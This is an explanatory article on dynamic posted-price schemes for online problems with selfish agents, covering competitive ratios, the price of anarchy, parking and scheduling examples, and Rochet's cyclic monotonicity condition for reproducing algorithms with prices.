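# The price of anarchy of dynamic posted prices when selfish agents arrive one at a time

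## Online decisions, selfish arrivals and posted prices

In computer science, an online problem is one in which requests arrive one at a time and each decision is final before the next request appears. A dispatcher who assigns taxis as calls come in faces such a problem. Researchers usually assume that a central authority makes the decisions and everyone complies. Often, though, the requests come from people who choose for themselves, and the authority can influence them only by making some choices more expensive than others. A dynamic posted-price scheme sets a price on every possible decision before each person arrives, using only what the price setter has observed so far. Its price of anarchy measures how much worse the outcome of everyone's selfish choices can be, in the worst case, than the best outcome achievable by someone who knew the whole sequence in advance.

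Street parking is an everyday example. From 2011 to 2013, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) ran a pilot called SFpark, which used sensors in the road to detect parked cars. About every eight weeks, according to SFMTA's *SFpark Pilot Project Evaluation Summary* (2014), the agency raised the hourly rate by 25 cents on blocks that were more than 80 percent full on average and lowered it on blocks below 60 percent. It now applies a similar rule across the city about once a quarter, using meter payments to estimate occupancy, according to SFMTA's *Citywide Meter Rate Adjustments*. Drivers aren't asked where they are going; they weigh the rate against the walk and choose where to park. In the theoretical version, prices can change after every car, and the goal is to keep the total distance between parked cars and their drivers' destinations small, rather than to keep spaces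 open on every block as SFpark aims to do.

### Deciding without the future

The standard measure for online decisions goes back to *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules* (Sleator and Tarjan, 1985). The paper studies an unsorted list in which fetching the i-th item costs i, and a simple rule that moves each item to the front after it is fetched. Most earlier work had analysed the average cost of such rules on requests drawn from a probability distribution. Sleator and Tarjan instead compared the rule with the offline optimum, the best sequence of decisions for someone who knows all requests in advance. They proved that move-to-front never costs more than twice the offline optimum on any sequence that starts from an empty list. A similar rule, which swaps the fetched item with the one in front of it, has no such guarantee. If the requests alternate between the last two items,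 the two keep trading places at the end of the list and every fetch has a high cost.

Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, put the comparison in a general form. A sequence of requests r₁, …, rₙ arrives. The answer to request i may depend on r₁, …, rᵢ and on nothing later, not even on how long the sequence will be. An online algorithm is c-competitive if, on every sequence,

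cost(algorithm) ≤ c · cost(offline optimum) + a constant.

The smallest such c is the algorithm's competitive ratio. The constant accounts for start-up costs, so the ratio describes long sequences. The measure is deliberately pessimistic, but it requires no guess about which requests are likely, and a good ratio holds under any distribution of requests.

Since the bound must hold on every sequence, theorists imagine an adversary who knows the algorithm and picks the sequence to make it perform badly. Paging, the management of a computer's fast memory, shows how much harm such an adversary can do. Suppose the memory holds K pages and a program uses K + 1. One page is always missing, and if the algorithm is deterministic, the adversary can work out which one and request it, so every request is a miss. Someone who knew the sequence could do much better by dropping, at each miss, the page whose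 next request is furthest in the future, a rule that Albers, in *Online algorithms*, credits to Belady. All the other pages in memory must be requested before the dropped one is, so misses occur at most once in K requests. Therefore, no deterministic algorithm can have a ratio below K.

Randomisation weakens an adversary who cannot see the coin tosses. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm's description but must write down the entire request sequence before the algorithm makes any move. The algorithm's cost is then an expected value, and for paging the best ratio drops from K to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which grows like the logarithm of K. With room for 100 pages, the ratio is about 5.2 instead of 100. Ben-David and colleagues also considered adversaries who adapt to the algorithm's answers. They proved that randomisation does not help against the most powerful of these, who chooses each request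 after seeing the earlier answers and then serves the whole sequence optimally at the end. Analyses of random prices usually assume an oblivious adversary, who settles every driver's destination before any price is drawn.

### Agents in place of requests

Cohen, Eden and colleagues (2015), in *Pricing Online Decisions*, kept the sequence of requests and the quantity to optimise, which they call the target function, and changed who decides. Behind each request they put a selfish agent. Agent i has a type tᵢ, private information that fixes the agent's value tᵢ(s) for every decision s open to it. Costs count as negative values. A driver's type, for instance, amounts to her destination, and her value for a parking space is minus the distance she would have to walk from it. If all decisions are free, she takes the one with the highest value. If decision s carries a price P(s), she maximises

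u(s) = t(s) − P(s).

Economists call a utility of this form quasilinear. The payment is subtracted directly, so each dollar paid reduces utility by the same amount however long the walk, and walking and paying are measured in the same unit.

Suppose a driver's nearest free parking spaces are 100 metres to the left of her destination and 300 metres to the right, and prices are expressed in metres of walking. Without prices, she goes left. A surcharge of 250 on the left-hand space raises its total cost to 350, compared with 300 for the other, so she goes right. The designer might want this because a later driver could need the left-hand space far more. The objective function includes the 300 metres the first driver walks but not any fee. Arndt, Ascher and Pruhs (2023) stress in *An O(log n)-Competitive Posted-Price Algorithm for Online Matching on the Line* that the parking agency in this model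 wants low social cost and has no interest in revenue.

In the simplest posted-price setting, there is one good, and each buyer either buys or leaves. *Posted Price Mechanisms for Online Allocation with Diseconomies of Scale* (2025) models a seller whose production costs rise with each unit. The seller posts a price pₜ for buyer t, who buys exactly when her value vₜ is at least pₜ. The seller must set pₜ without knowing what later buyers would pay.

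*Makespan Minimization via Posted Prices* (Feldman, Fiat and Roytman, 2017) gives a small example in which selfish choices delay the last job and a price prevents the delay. Two machines process jobs in order of arrival, one at speed 1 and the other at speed 1/2, and the designer wants the last job to finish as early as possible. A job of size 1/2 arrives first, then a job of size 1. The owner of the small job picks the fast machine, where it finishes at time 1/2 instead of 1. The owner of the large job then picks the same machine, because finishing at 1.5 beats finishing at 2. If the small job had gone to the slow machine, both jobs could have finished at time 1. The designer can achieve this by charging slightly more than 1/2 for the fast machine. Counting finishing time plus price, the small job's owner now faces a total of 1 on the slow machine and slightly more than 1 on the fast one,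 and so chooses the slow one. The large job's owner still prefers the fast machine, at a little over 1.5 against 3. Feldman and colleagues rightly call the example somewhat misleading, because the price is set for two jobs that the designer knows, whereas a usable scheme has to cope with any jobs in any order.

Asking people for their types and running a good online algorithm on the answers does not work, because people would lie. Amos Fiat, who worked on both of these pricing papers, illustrated this in a 2017 lecture at the Collège de France with a parking algorithm by Anupam Gupta and Kevin Lewi. The algorithm sends each driver at random to the nearest free space on the left or right of her stated destination, with the odds favouring the closer one. A driver whose nearest free spaces are 100 metres to the left and 300 metres to the right would go left with probability 3/4 and walk 150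 metres on average. If she instead claims a destination right beside the left-hand space, she almost certainly gets that space and walks 100 metres. Every driver can lie in the same way, and the algorithm's guarantee, which concerns true destinations, then no longer applies.

Under posted prices, a driver has no reason to lie about her type. The prices are posted before she arrives, so they cannot depend on her type or on anything she might say about it. Her best option is to take the decision s that maximises t(s) − P(s), which is what she does anyway. Economists call an arrangement truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, when honesty is an agent's best course regardless of what the others do, and posted prices have this property without any further design. The argument assumes that the driver arrives only once, at a time she does not control. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge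 that real drivers might circle the block and wait for the prices to change.

### Who decides, and with what knowledge

The three arrangements described so far for handling the same sequence differ mainly in what the designer knows when acting.

| | Online algorithm | Online mechanism | Dynamic posted prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the current request | the true request | the agent's report | none |
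| Knowledge of the past | all earlier requests and decisions | earlier reports and decisions | whatever an observer could see of earlier choices |
| Who takes the decision | the designer | the designer, who also sets a payment | the agent, after reading the prices |
| What the designer must rely on | true requests and obedience | truthful reports and obedience | agents following their own interest |

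Nobody using any of the three knows the future. Assuming that agents will obey an online mechanism is a strong assumption. Cohen and colleagues remark that such a mechanism can "(magically?)" enforce its decisions, and Fiat invited his audience to try telling drivers that they can't park here and must go there. With posted prices, only payment has to be enforced. The agent needs to know her own type, the prices and the current state, such as which spaces are free. She does not have to understand how the designer set the prices or trust the designer's reasoning.

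The price setter has less information than an online algorithm. Cohen and colleagues compare the price setter to a supermarket, which can see what its customers buy but not what they plan to cook. Similarly, a parking authority with sensors learns which spaces are taken but may never learn where the drivers went. An online algorithm can tailor its decision to the current request, while the price setter has to post one list of prices that works for every type of agent who might arrive next. Arndt and colleagues point out that any posted-price scheme is also a valid online algorithm, so it cannot achieve a better ratio than the best online algorithm. Researchers want to know how much worse its ratio has to be.

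In a truthful mechanism, once the past is fixed, an agent's payment can depend only on the decision, so the payment is a price for that decision. If two reports led to the same decision but different payments, an agent whose honest report carried the higher payment would gain by submitting the other one. *Competitive analysis of incentive compatible on-line auctions* (Lavi and Nisan, 2004) characterised the truthful auctions for bidders who arrive at different times. According to Cohen and colleagues, these are exactly the auctions that offer each bidder a menu of prices for different quantities.

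Mechanisms and posted-price schemes are not perfectly equivalent. Feldman and colleagues note that a mechanism can be turned into a posted-price scheme only if it settles payments immediately. They also note that a mechanism may rely on breaking ties according to the agent's type, whereas an agent facing posted prices may choose either of two decisions if indifferent between them. A mechanism's designer can also use earlier agents' truthful reports to set later menus, but a price setter who only observes the agents does not have those reports.

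### Where the question came from

The phrase "price of anarchy" grew out of work on the Internet. In *Worst-case equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) asked how much performance a network loses because its users act selfishly and no authority directs them. They proposed measuring this loss by the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no user gains by deviating alone. They originally called the measure the "coordination ratio", as they recall in the paper's journal version (2009).

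Suppose two users, each with one unit of traffic, choose between two identical links. If each tosses a coin, neither can do better by changing strategy, but they choose the same link half the time. The busier link therefore carries 1.5 units on average, compared with one unit if a coordinator assigned the users to separate links. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that 3/2 is the worst possible ratio for two identical links, however many users there are. They presented this loss from lack of coordination alongside two losses that computer scientists already knew how to measure, those from lack of information, which is studied in online algorithms, and from lack of computing power.

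Their users all choose at once. When agents arrive one at a time and can see what earlier agents did, the coin-tossing collision disappears, since the second user takes the empty link. The difficulty is instead that future arrivals are unknown. Lavi and Nisan, who first presented their auctions at a conference in 2000, studied both selfish bidders and unknown future bids. For a large number of identical items, they found a truthful auction with the best possible competitive ratio for both the seller's revenue and the total value to the bidders.

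For most of the following fifteen years, work on online mechanisms stayed with auctions, where the designer wants to maximize some quantity. Cohen and colleagues applied posted prices to general online problems in which the designer wants to minimize a cost, such as switching machines between states, moving servers to customers, and parking cars. Restating a cost as a benefit leaves the optimal solution unchanged but changes the ratios used to measure performance. If a town values parking everyone at 100 and the walking costs 10 when it could have cost 1, the net benefit is 90 out of a possible 99, but the walking cost is ten times the minimum. A guarantee about benefits can therefore be almost useless for bounding costs. The designer in these problems lacks both an offline planner's information and the power to give orders, and Cohen and colleagues adopted the existing term "price of anarchy"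 for the combined loss.

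## How the price of anarchy is defined and how it relates to the competitive ratio

A price of anarchy belongs to one particular pricing scheme. Cohen and colleagues write the scheme as P = P₁, P₂, …, where Pᵢ lists the prices that agent i finds on arrival, and the agents' types as t = t₁, …, tₙ. Agent i has a set Sᵢ of decisions open to her and, as before, the utility uᵢ(s) = tᵢ(s) − Pᵢ(s). An equilibrium is a sequence of decisions in which every agent takes one with the highest utility available to her:

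eq(P, t) = { (s₁, …, sₙ) : for every i, sᵢ maximises uᵢ over Sᵢ }.

One can find the equilibria by going through the agents in order of arrival. Agent 1 reads P₁ and takes her best decision. Her choice may remove an option for agent 2 and may also change agent 2's prices, because the price setter can react to it. If no agent is ever indifferent between two decisions, the set eq(P, t) has exactly one member. At each tie, the agent can take either decision, which gives two possible paths, and an early tie can lead to very different prices and choices later.

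### Two drivers and two free spaces

Suppose a street has parking spaces at positions 0, 4 and 10, and the one at 4 is already taken. Two drivers arrive, and each must take one of the free spaces. Driver 1 is heading for position 4, and driver 2 is heading for either 0 or 10.

If parking is free, driver 1 takes space 0, which is a walk of 4 rather than 6, and driver 2 is left with space 10. If driver 2 was heading for 10, the total walk is 4, the lowest possible. If she was heading for 0, she walks 10 and the total is 14. Someone who knew her destination would have sent driver 1 to space 10, for a total of 6.

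A surcharge on space 0 can lower or raise the total walking distance, depending on where driver 2 is heading. At a surcharge of 3, driver 1 compares 4 + 3 = 7 with 6 and goes to space 10. If driver 2 is heading for 0, the total is 6, which is optimal. If she is heading for 10, she has to park at space 0 and walk back, so the total is 6 + 10 = 16, where 4 was possible.

| Surcharge on space 0 | Driver 1 takes | Total / optimum if driver 2 is heading for 0 | Total / optimum if driver 2 is heading for 10 | Worst ratio |
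|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | space 0 | 14/6 | 4/4 | about 2.3 |
| 2 | either (a tie) | 6/6 or 14/6 | 4/4 or 16/4 | 4 |
| 3 | space 10 | 6/6 | 16/4 | 4 |

A price that improves the outcome on one sequence worsens it on the other, and the designer must set it before knowing which sequence is under way. A random surcharge, which an adversary cannot anticipate, does better on this pair than any fixed one. Almost any scheme would look good if judged on a single well-chosen sequence. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati make the same observation about systems of selfish users in general in *Coordination Mechanisms*. No online algorithm has the lowest cost on every input, and no mechanism minimizes the cost of the worst equilibrium on every input, so both have to be judged by their worst ratio to the optimum.

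### The two ratios

Let f(t, s) be the value of the target function when agents of types t take decisions s, and let opt(t) be the offline optimum for t. For a cost problem, Cohen and colleagues define the price of anarchy of P as

PoA(P) = max f(t, s) / f(t, opt(t)), over all t and all s in eq(P, t).

This number is at least 1, and smaller is better. For a benefit problem they define it as

PoA(P) = min f(t, s) / f(t, opt(t)), over all t and all s in eq(P, t).

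This number is at most 1, and larger is better. In both cases the agents and the offline optimum face the same sequence of types, and f is the function that an online algorithm for the same problem would optimise. Often f is the sum of the agents' own costs or values, as in parking, but in scheduling it can be the time at which the last job finishes.

The maximum in the parking example covers every destination on the street, so the result is worse than the table suggests. Under free parking, the hardest case is when driver 1 is heading for position 5 and is indifferent between the two spaces. Driver 2 may be heading for whichever space she takes, and the total walk is then 5 + 10 = 15 against an optimum of 5. The price of anarchy of free parking on this street is therefore 3. With a surcharge of 3 on space 0, the point of indifference moves to 3.5. A driver heading there who chooses space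 10 walks 6.5. If driver 2 is also heading for 10, the total walk is 16.5 against an optimum of 3.5, a ratio of about 4.7.

Both calculations assume that an indifferent driver makes the choice that turns out badly. The designer cannot rule this out, because the driver has no reason to care which option suits the designer. The assumption makes little difference for drivers, who can be heading for any point on a line, since moving a destination a few centimetres to one side would break the tie and barely change the ratio. It matters more when there are only a few possible types. Suppose there are two tickets, A and B. Buyer 1 values either one at 1, and buyer 2 values ticket A at 1 and has no use for B. If both tickets are free, buyer 1 may take B, for a total value of 2, or A, for a total of 1. The definition uses the worse outcome, so the ratio is 1/2.

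Payments are absent from f because a parking fee only moves money from the driver to the town, and it affects how far she walks only by changing where she parks. Counting fees as costs would also make the ratio arbitrary. As Cohen and colleagues note, adding the same constant to all prices changes no agent's decision if she must take one of the priced options. If f included fees, raising every price by 100 would appear to make the outcome much worse, even though every car ended up in the same place. In the model of Christodoulou and colleagues, the designer instead influences users by reordering jobs or slowing machines down. These delays are real losses, so they include them in the cost of the equilibrium, but they still compute the optimum at the machines' original speeds.

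When the scheme draws its prices at random, Cohen and colleagues replace the cost of the equilibrium with its expected value:

PoA(P) = max E[f(t, s)] / f(t, opt(t)).

The adversary is oblivious, so the optimum is deterministic. Each agent sees the drawn prices before she chooses, so she faces no uncertainty about them. The expectation is only over the designer's random choice of prices.

Randomizing the price improves the ratio in the two-ticket example. If the designer puts a one-cent price on one ticket, buyer 1 takes the other, and an adversary can pick a buyer 2 who wants only the ticket that buyer 1 took. Any fixed choice therefore leaves the ratio at 1/2. If the designer instead tosses a coin to decide which ticket costs a cent, buyer 1 takes the ticket that buyer 2 wants with probability 1/2. The total value is then equally likely to be 1 or 2, so its expected value is 1.5 out of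 a possible 2, for a ratio of 3/4.

### Why costs and benefits need separate ratios

Maximising social welfare, the sum of the agents' values, leads to the same decisions as minimising social cost but gives a different ratio, as in the example of the town that values parking everyone at 100. The welfare ratio also depends on how highly the drivers value a space. Suppose each driver in the parking example values a space at v, so that welfare is 2v minus the total walk. Under free parking, with driver 2 heading for 0, the total walk is 14 and the optimum is 6. If v is 50, welfare is 86 out of a possible 94, or 91 percent. If v is 10, welfare is 6 out of a possible 14, or 43 percent. If v is 6, welfare is −2 out of a possible 6, so the ratio is negative and measures nothing useful. The drivers park in the same spaces in all three cases, so the cost ratio is 14/6 in each.

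Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2009), in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, faced this difficulty in a setting without online arrivals. A mechanism must decide which people to serve and recover the cost of the service from them. Welfare is the value to those served minus the cost of serving them. Feigenbaum and colleagues had shown that truthful mechanisms whose revenue must stay within a constant factor of the cost cannot guarantee any positive fraction of the best possible welfare. In the bad cases, the value of serving people barely exceeds the cost, and the mechanism serves no one. Roughgarden and Sundararajan therefore measured social cost, the cost of the service plus the value lost by everyone who goes without it, which equals a constant minus welfare. For a large class of problems, in which adding a person costs less the larger the group already is, they showed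 that a well-known mechanism with no welfare guarantee stays within a factor 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k of the lowest social cost, where k is the number of people an optimal solution serves.

The choice between measuring cost and measuring benefit also affects which techniques are available. Feldman and colleagues mention a standard method for benefit problems, "classify and randomly select", in which the designer sorts requests into classes of similar value, picks one class at random and ignores the rest. With few classes, this keeps a fair share of the benefit in expectation, and it often leads to a truthful mechanism. The designer can't ignore requests in cost problems such as parking and scheduling, because every car has to park and every job has to run. Feldman and colleagues say that such problems need entirely different techniques.

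### How it differs from the price of anarchy of a simultaneous game

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou defined the original price of anarchy using the worst Nash equilibrium because they wanted to measure how much is lost when users don't coordinate. Earlier research had compared the optimum with the best Nash equilibrium, which in effect assumes that users coordinate on a good one.

A Nash equilibrium is more demanding than eq(P, t), because each user's best choice depends on what the others are doing at the same moment. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou note that the number of equilibria in their network is in general exponential in the number of users and links, and that users may not easily reach one without coordination. It is therefore reasonable to doubt whether real users would behave as the analysis assumes.

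Posted prices avoid most of that doubt. A driver acts once, after seeing the prices and the free spaces. Later arrivals cannot change her walk or her fee, so her best choice doesn't depend on what they do, and she can find it by comparing the combined cost of walk and fee for each free space. This fails if later arrivals affect an agent's cost, for instance on a machine that divides its time among all its jobs. The online price of anarchy therefore rests on a weaker behavioural assumption than the original.

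The benchmark is harder to match in the online problem than in the network game because it is the offline optimum, which also takes account of everyone who will arrive later. In the network game, the optimum is the assignment a coordinator would choose for users who are all present.

Christodoulou and colleagues studied an intermediate case. Their designer fixes a scheduling rule for each of m identical machines before knowing the jobs, an adversary then picks the jobs, and the jobs' owners choose machines simultaneously. They explicitly compare a mechanism to an online algorithm and its price of anarchy to the algorithm's competitive ratio. With well-chosen rules, they reduced the price of anarchy from a quantity that grows slowly with m to 4/3 − 1/(3m). Unlike in a typical online problem, there is no sequence of irrevocable decisions.

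### Separating the two losses

A price of anarchy of 3 on the parking street could mean that selfish drivers park badly, or that nobody could have parked them well without knowing the future. Comparing it with the competitive ratio of the best online algorithm distinguishes between the two, because that algorithm also runs without information about future arrivals but decides where each driver parks.

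A deterministic algorithm that sees driver 1 heading for position 5 must also commit her to one of the two spaces, and driver 2 may then be heading for that one. No deterministic algorithm can therefore have a ratio below 3 on this street. Free parking achieves exactly 3, so all of its loss comes from not knowing the future, and selfishness adds nothing. With the surcharge of 3, the ratio rises to about 4.7, entirely because the price is badly chosen.

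Let c be the lowest competitive ratio of any online algorithm for a cost problem, and p the lowest price of anarchy of any posted-price scheme. Then p is at least c, and p/c measures how much the designer loses by having to work through prices. Bender, Krishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Competitively Pricing Parking in a Tree*, point to the k-server problem, in which k mobile servers must travel to requests as they appear, as a case where this loss is minimal. On a line, the best deterministic algorithm has a competitive ratio of k, and Cohen and colleagues found prices with a price of anarchy of k, so these prices do as well as that algorithm. But Feldman and colleagues proved that prices do much worse than algorithms when jobs run at unrelated speeds on different machines.

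In their version of the problem, Cohen and colleagues call the price of anarchy when all prices are zero "the cost of free parking". The gap between this number and p shows how much pricing can improve on greedy behaviour. If the two are close, the designer may as well keep prices at zero.

The comparison with c can be misleading when randomness is allowed. As in paging, a random algorithm may do much better than any deterministic one, so a random pricing scheme that matches the best deterministic algorithm may still do much worse than the best random one. The comparison can also mislead because c is often unknown. For parking on a line with n spaces, Arndt and colleagues found prices whose ratio is of order log n, which matches the best known algorithm. But the strongest lower bound they cite for random algorithms is of order √(log n), so someone could still find a better algorithm that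 prices might not match.

### A second name and an additive constant

Most later papers call the same quantity a competitive ratio. Feldman and colleagues, Bender and colleagues, and Arndt and colleagues all call pricing schemes "competitive", meaning that the bound holds when agents choose selfishly at the posted prices. Cohen and colleagues themselves use both terms.

The definitions differ in one detail, the additive constant in the standard definition of a competitive ratio. Feldman and colleagues keep it, while the 2015 definition by Cohen and colleagues omits it. Cohen and colleagues had included a constant in a 2014 draft of the paper. For systems that switch between states, they subtracted from the agents' total cost an amount that could depend on the distances between states but not on the sequence of tasks.

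When sequences can go on indefinitely, the constant is harmless, and it prevents a short sequence with an optimum of zero from making the ratio infinite. But in parking, the number of cars cannot exceed the number of spaces. On the street with two free spaces, no outcome costs more than 20, so a constant of 20 would make every scheme 1-competitive, including one that sends both drivers to the wrong end. A guarantee for parking is informative only if it has no constant, or if the constant stays the same when the street gets longer.

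### What the price setter can observe

The definition of P leaves open what the price setter may know about earlier agents. Cohen and colleagues make this explicit with a function h. Before agent i arrives, the h-observable history is

h(t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁; s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁),

and the scheme must compute Pᵢ from this alone. If h returns its whole input, the price setter knows every past type and decision. If h always returns the same thing, the prices cannot react to anything and are static. One function hides more than another if it can be computed from the other but not the reverse.

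For a parking authority with sensors, h shows which spaces past drivers took. Cohen and colleagues warn that collecting types can seriously violate people's privacy. They prefer to assume as little as possible about the observable history, because a scheme that needs less information works in more settings.

Choices still reveal something about types. If parking is free and driver 1 takes space 0, her destination is at or to the left of 5. If space 0 carries a surcharge of 3, the same choice means her destination is at or to the left of 3.5. The price setter learns which side of a threshold the destination is on, and the prices determine the threshold. How much remains hidden depends on the problem. In the k-server problem, a server ends up exactly where the request was, so an observer who sees the servers' positions can work out each past agent's type.

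### Four ratios in order

Cohen and colleagues list four ways of running the same online problem, each with its own best achievable ratio. For a cost problem, the ratios satisfy

online algorithm ≤ truthful mechanism that knows all past types ≤ truthful mechanism with an h-observable history ≤ posted prices with the same h-observable history.

For a benefit problem the inequalities point the other way. They follow from showing that each arrangement can imitate the one to its right.

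An online algorithm can imitate a truthful mechanism by applying the mechanism's decision rule to the true requests and leaving out the payments. Since agents would have reported truthfully to the mechanism, the decisions and the cost are the same.

A truthful mechanism that has access to all past types can compute h from them and use only h, so it can do whatever a mechanism restricted to h can do.

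A truthful mechanism with history h can simulate posted prices with the same history. It computes the prices, the agent reports her type, and the mechanism gives her the decision that is best for her at those prices and charges her the price of that decision. Her report does not affect the prices, so she has no reason to lie. The mechanism can break ties between her best decisions either way, so its total cost is no higher than that of the worst equilibrium under the prices.

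Ties are also one reason why the last inequality might be strict. Suppose two machines have equal speed. Any given job takes equally long on both, so the difference between an owner's total costs on the two machines doesn't depend on the size of her job. Posted prices can therefore make all owners prefer the same machine or make them all indifferent, but they cannot direct large jobs to one machine and small jobs to the other. A mechanism can do this by setting payments that make everyone indifferent, having owners report their job sizes, and using the reports to break ties. Owners gain nothing by lying because they don't care which machine they get.

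Cohen and colleagues leave open whether any stronger relation between the four ratios holds in general. The differences disappear in some settings. When the designer wants to maximise welfare and knows the probability distributions of buyers' values, offering each buyer a list of prices for sets of items can implement any online allocation mechanism with no loss of welfare. *Multi-Unit Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* (2025) credits this result to Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, in *Power of Posted-price Mechanisms for Prophet Inequalities*. Cohen and colleagues' definition of the price of anarchy assumes no such distributions, and the designer has to find prices that perform well for every sequence of types.

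## Which online algorithms prices can reproduce

A natural way to find prices with a low price of anarchy is to take an online algorithm with a good competitive ratio and look for prices that lead selfish agents to the same decisions. One can check whether such prices exist one agent at a time. Just before an agent arrives, the past is fixed, and the algorithm amounts to a rule x that assigns a decision x(t) to every type t she might have. In parking, x gives the space for each possible destination. Prices P reproduce the rule if every type t finds x(t) at least as good as any other decision s:

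t(x(t)) − P(x(t)) ≥ t(s) − P(s).

The same list P must satisfy this for all types at once.

### The cycle test

Pick any types t₁, …, tₖ and let sⱼ be the decision that the rule assigns to tⱼ. If some prices reproduce the rule, type t₁ does not prefer s₂ at those prices, t₂ does not prefer s₃, and so on round to tₖ, which does not prefer s₁:

tⱼ(sⱼ) − P(sⱼ) ≥ tⱼ(sⱼ₊₁) − P(sⱼ₊₁), with sₖ₊₁ = s₁.

Now add the k inequalities. Each price occurs once on the left and once on the right, so the prices cancel and leave

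t₁(s₁) + t₂(s₂) + … + tₖ(sₖ) ≥ t₁(s₂) + t₂(s₃) + … + tₖ(s₁).

A rule is cyclically monotone if, for any finite list of types arranged in a cycle, giving each type's decision to the next type never increases their total value. The condition doesn't involve prices, so one can check it from the algorithm alone.

Rochet (1987), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context*, also proved the converse: prices can reproduce any cyclically monotone rule. The result extends a theorem about convex functions by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar, as Rochet (2024) recalls in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*.

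Suppose a straight road has free parking spaces A, B and C at kilometres 0, 3 and 6. An algorithm sends drivers to A if their destination is at kilometre 2 or less, to B if it is between 2 and 5, and to C if it is beyond 5. The rule favours the space behind the driver's destination. For example, someone heading for kilometre 2 walks 2 km from A even though B is only 1 km away. Surcharges of 0, 1 and 2 on A, B and C reproduce this rule.

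If the road is instead a ring 9 km long and the rule also covers the stretch between C and A, a driver heading for kilometre 8 parks at C. The drivers heading for kilometres 2, 5 and 8 must then each walk 2 km, although another space is 1 km away. They will do so only if B costs at least 1 more than A, C at least 1 more than B, and A at least 1 more than C, which is impossible. The rule also fails the cycle test, which does not involve prices, because the three drivers walk 6 km in total but would walk only 3 km if each took the next space round the ring.

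Comparing the drivers in pairs would have missed this. If only the drivers heading for 2 and 5 swap spaces, their total walk rises from 4 km to 5 km. Economists call the pairwise test weak monotonicity. According to *Interdependent Public Projects* (2022), it is sufficient when there are finitely many decisions and the set of possible types is convex, which means that any average of two types is also a possible type. Parking violates the convexity condition even on the straight road. A driver heading for A is 0, 3 and 6 km from the three spaces, and one heading for C is 6, 3 and 0 km from them. Their average is 3 km from every space, but no destination on the road is 3 km from all three.

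### A threshold when there are two decisions

With only two decisions, a and b, the pairwise test is enough. Let Δ(t) be the cost of a minus the cost of b for type t, before prices. If the rule assigns a to type t and b to type t′, the test requires that Δ(t) ≤ Δ(t′). So there is a threshold θ such that types with Δ below θ get a and types with Δ above θ get b. The designer can reproduce the rule by pricing b exactly θ above a. In the earlier example with free spaces at 0 and 10, a surcharge of 3 on space 0 corresponds to a threshold of −3, which is why drivers divided at position 3.5.

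A random threshold can reproduce a randomised algorithm if the algorithm chooses b with a probability that depends only on Δ and never falls as Δ rises. The designer draws θ so that it lies below Δ with that probability. For Gupta and Lewi's parking algorithm on the same street, a uniform draw between −10 and 10 works. With three or more decisions, the designer needs a distribution over whole rules. Each rule has to pass the cycle test because each agent sees the drawn prices before she chooses.

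### Prices as shortest paths

The proof that suitable prices exist also shows how to compute them. Müller, Perea and Wolf, in *Weak Monotonicity and Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility*, adapt Rochet's argument and describe a graph that Gui and colleagues and then Saks and Yu used. The graph has one node for each decision. The length of the edge from a to b is the smallest amount by which any type assigned to a prefers a to b, so it is negative if some such type prefers b.

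Pick one decision as the destination, and let P(a) be the length of the shortest path from a to it. If a cycle had negative total length, going round it again and again would make paths shorter without limit, and there would be no shortest path. Cyclic monotonicity rules this out. Going from a to b first cannot beat the shortest path from a, so P(a) is at most the length of the edge from a to b plus P(b). For any type t that the rule assigns to a,

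t(a) − t(b) ≥ length(a → b) ≥ P(a) − P(b),

so t has no reason to switch to b. Decisions that the rule never uses get a price too high for anyone to pay.

On the straight road, with A as the destination, the edge from B to A has length 1, because a driver heading for a point just beyond kilometre 2 prefers B to A by only about 2 − 1 = 1 km of walking. The edge from C to B also has length 1, and the direct edge from C to A has length 4. The shortest path from C therefore goes through B, and the surcharges at A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. Shortest paths can produce negative prices, but adding the same constant to every price removes them. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) avoids negative prices by measuring paths from an extra node at distance zero from all the others.

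The prices cancelled in the cycle test because utility is quasilinear. If each additional dollar paid reduces an agent's utility by more than the last, adding the inequalities no longer cancels the prices. Tian and Hu (2024), in *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer*, also found a cycle condition for such agents, provided that some payment can always compensate an agent for receiving one outcome instead of another. The pricing results for online problems all use the quasilinear version.

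### Agents who break ties themselves

Passing Rochet's test guarantees only that the algorithm's decision is among each agent's best options. At surcharges of 0, 1 and 2, a driver heading for exactly kilometre 2 is indifferent between A and B. The algorithm sends her to A, but she may go to B. Feldman and colleagues point out that a truthful mechanism can break such ties according to the agent's type. Such a mechanism could still send her to A.

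To leave agents no choice, the prices must make the algorithm's decision strictly better than every alternative. With finitely many types, this is possible exactly when the cycle inequality is strict for every cycle that involves more than one decision. Adding the strict inequalities around a cycle shows that this condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, because the designer can shorten every edge of the graph by a tiny amount without creating a negative cycle, and the resulting prices leave a small margin everywhere. The earlier rule that sends large jobs to one of two equally fast machines and small jobs to the other fails the strict test, because swapping a large job with a small one leaves the sum of their processing times unchanged.

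When types vary continuously, ties at the thresholds are unavoidable but often matter little. Cohen and colleagues say that agents "weakly follow" an algorithm if they depart from it only at ties, and they show that the bound for their server problem still holds despite these departures. Where ties matter more, the designer can start from an algorithm whose guarantee holds whichever option an indifferent agent chooses, as Feldman and colleagues did with their scheduling algorithm Flex-Fit.

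### Mimicry and monotonisation

Bender and colleagues distinguish two common ways of using these ideas. In mimicry, the designer sets prices so that a selfish agent takes each action with the same probability as an existing algorithm would. If this holds at every step, the agents and the algorithm pass through the same states with the same probabilities. Their expected costs are then equal on every sequence, so the price of anarchy equals the algorithm's competitive ratio.

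Cohen and colleagues give an example from a matching problem in which the designer has a fixed stock of items and wants to serve as many agents as possible. Each arriving agent can use some of the items and values all of those equally. An algorithm by Karp, Vazirani and Vazirani puts the items in a random order before any agents arrive, then gives each agent the first remaining item she can use. The designer can get the same result by giving the items, in that order, static prices of ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on, where ε is tiny, because each agent then buys the cheapest remaining item she can use.

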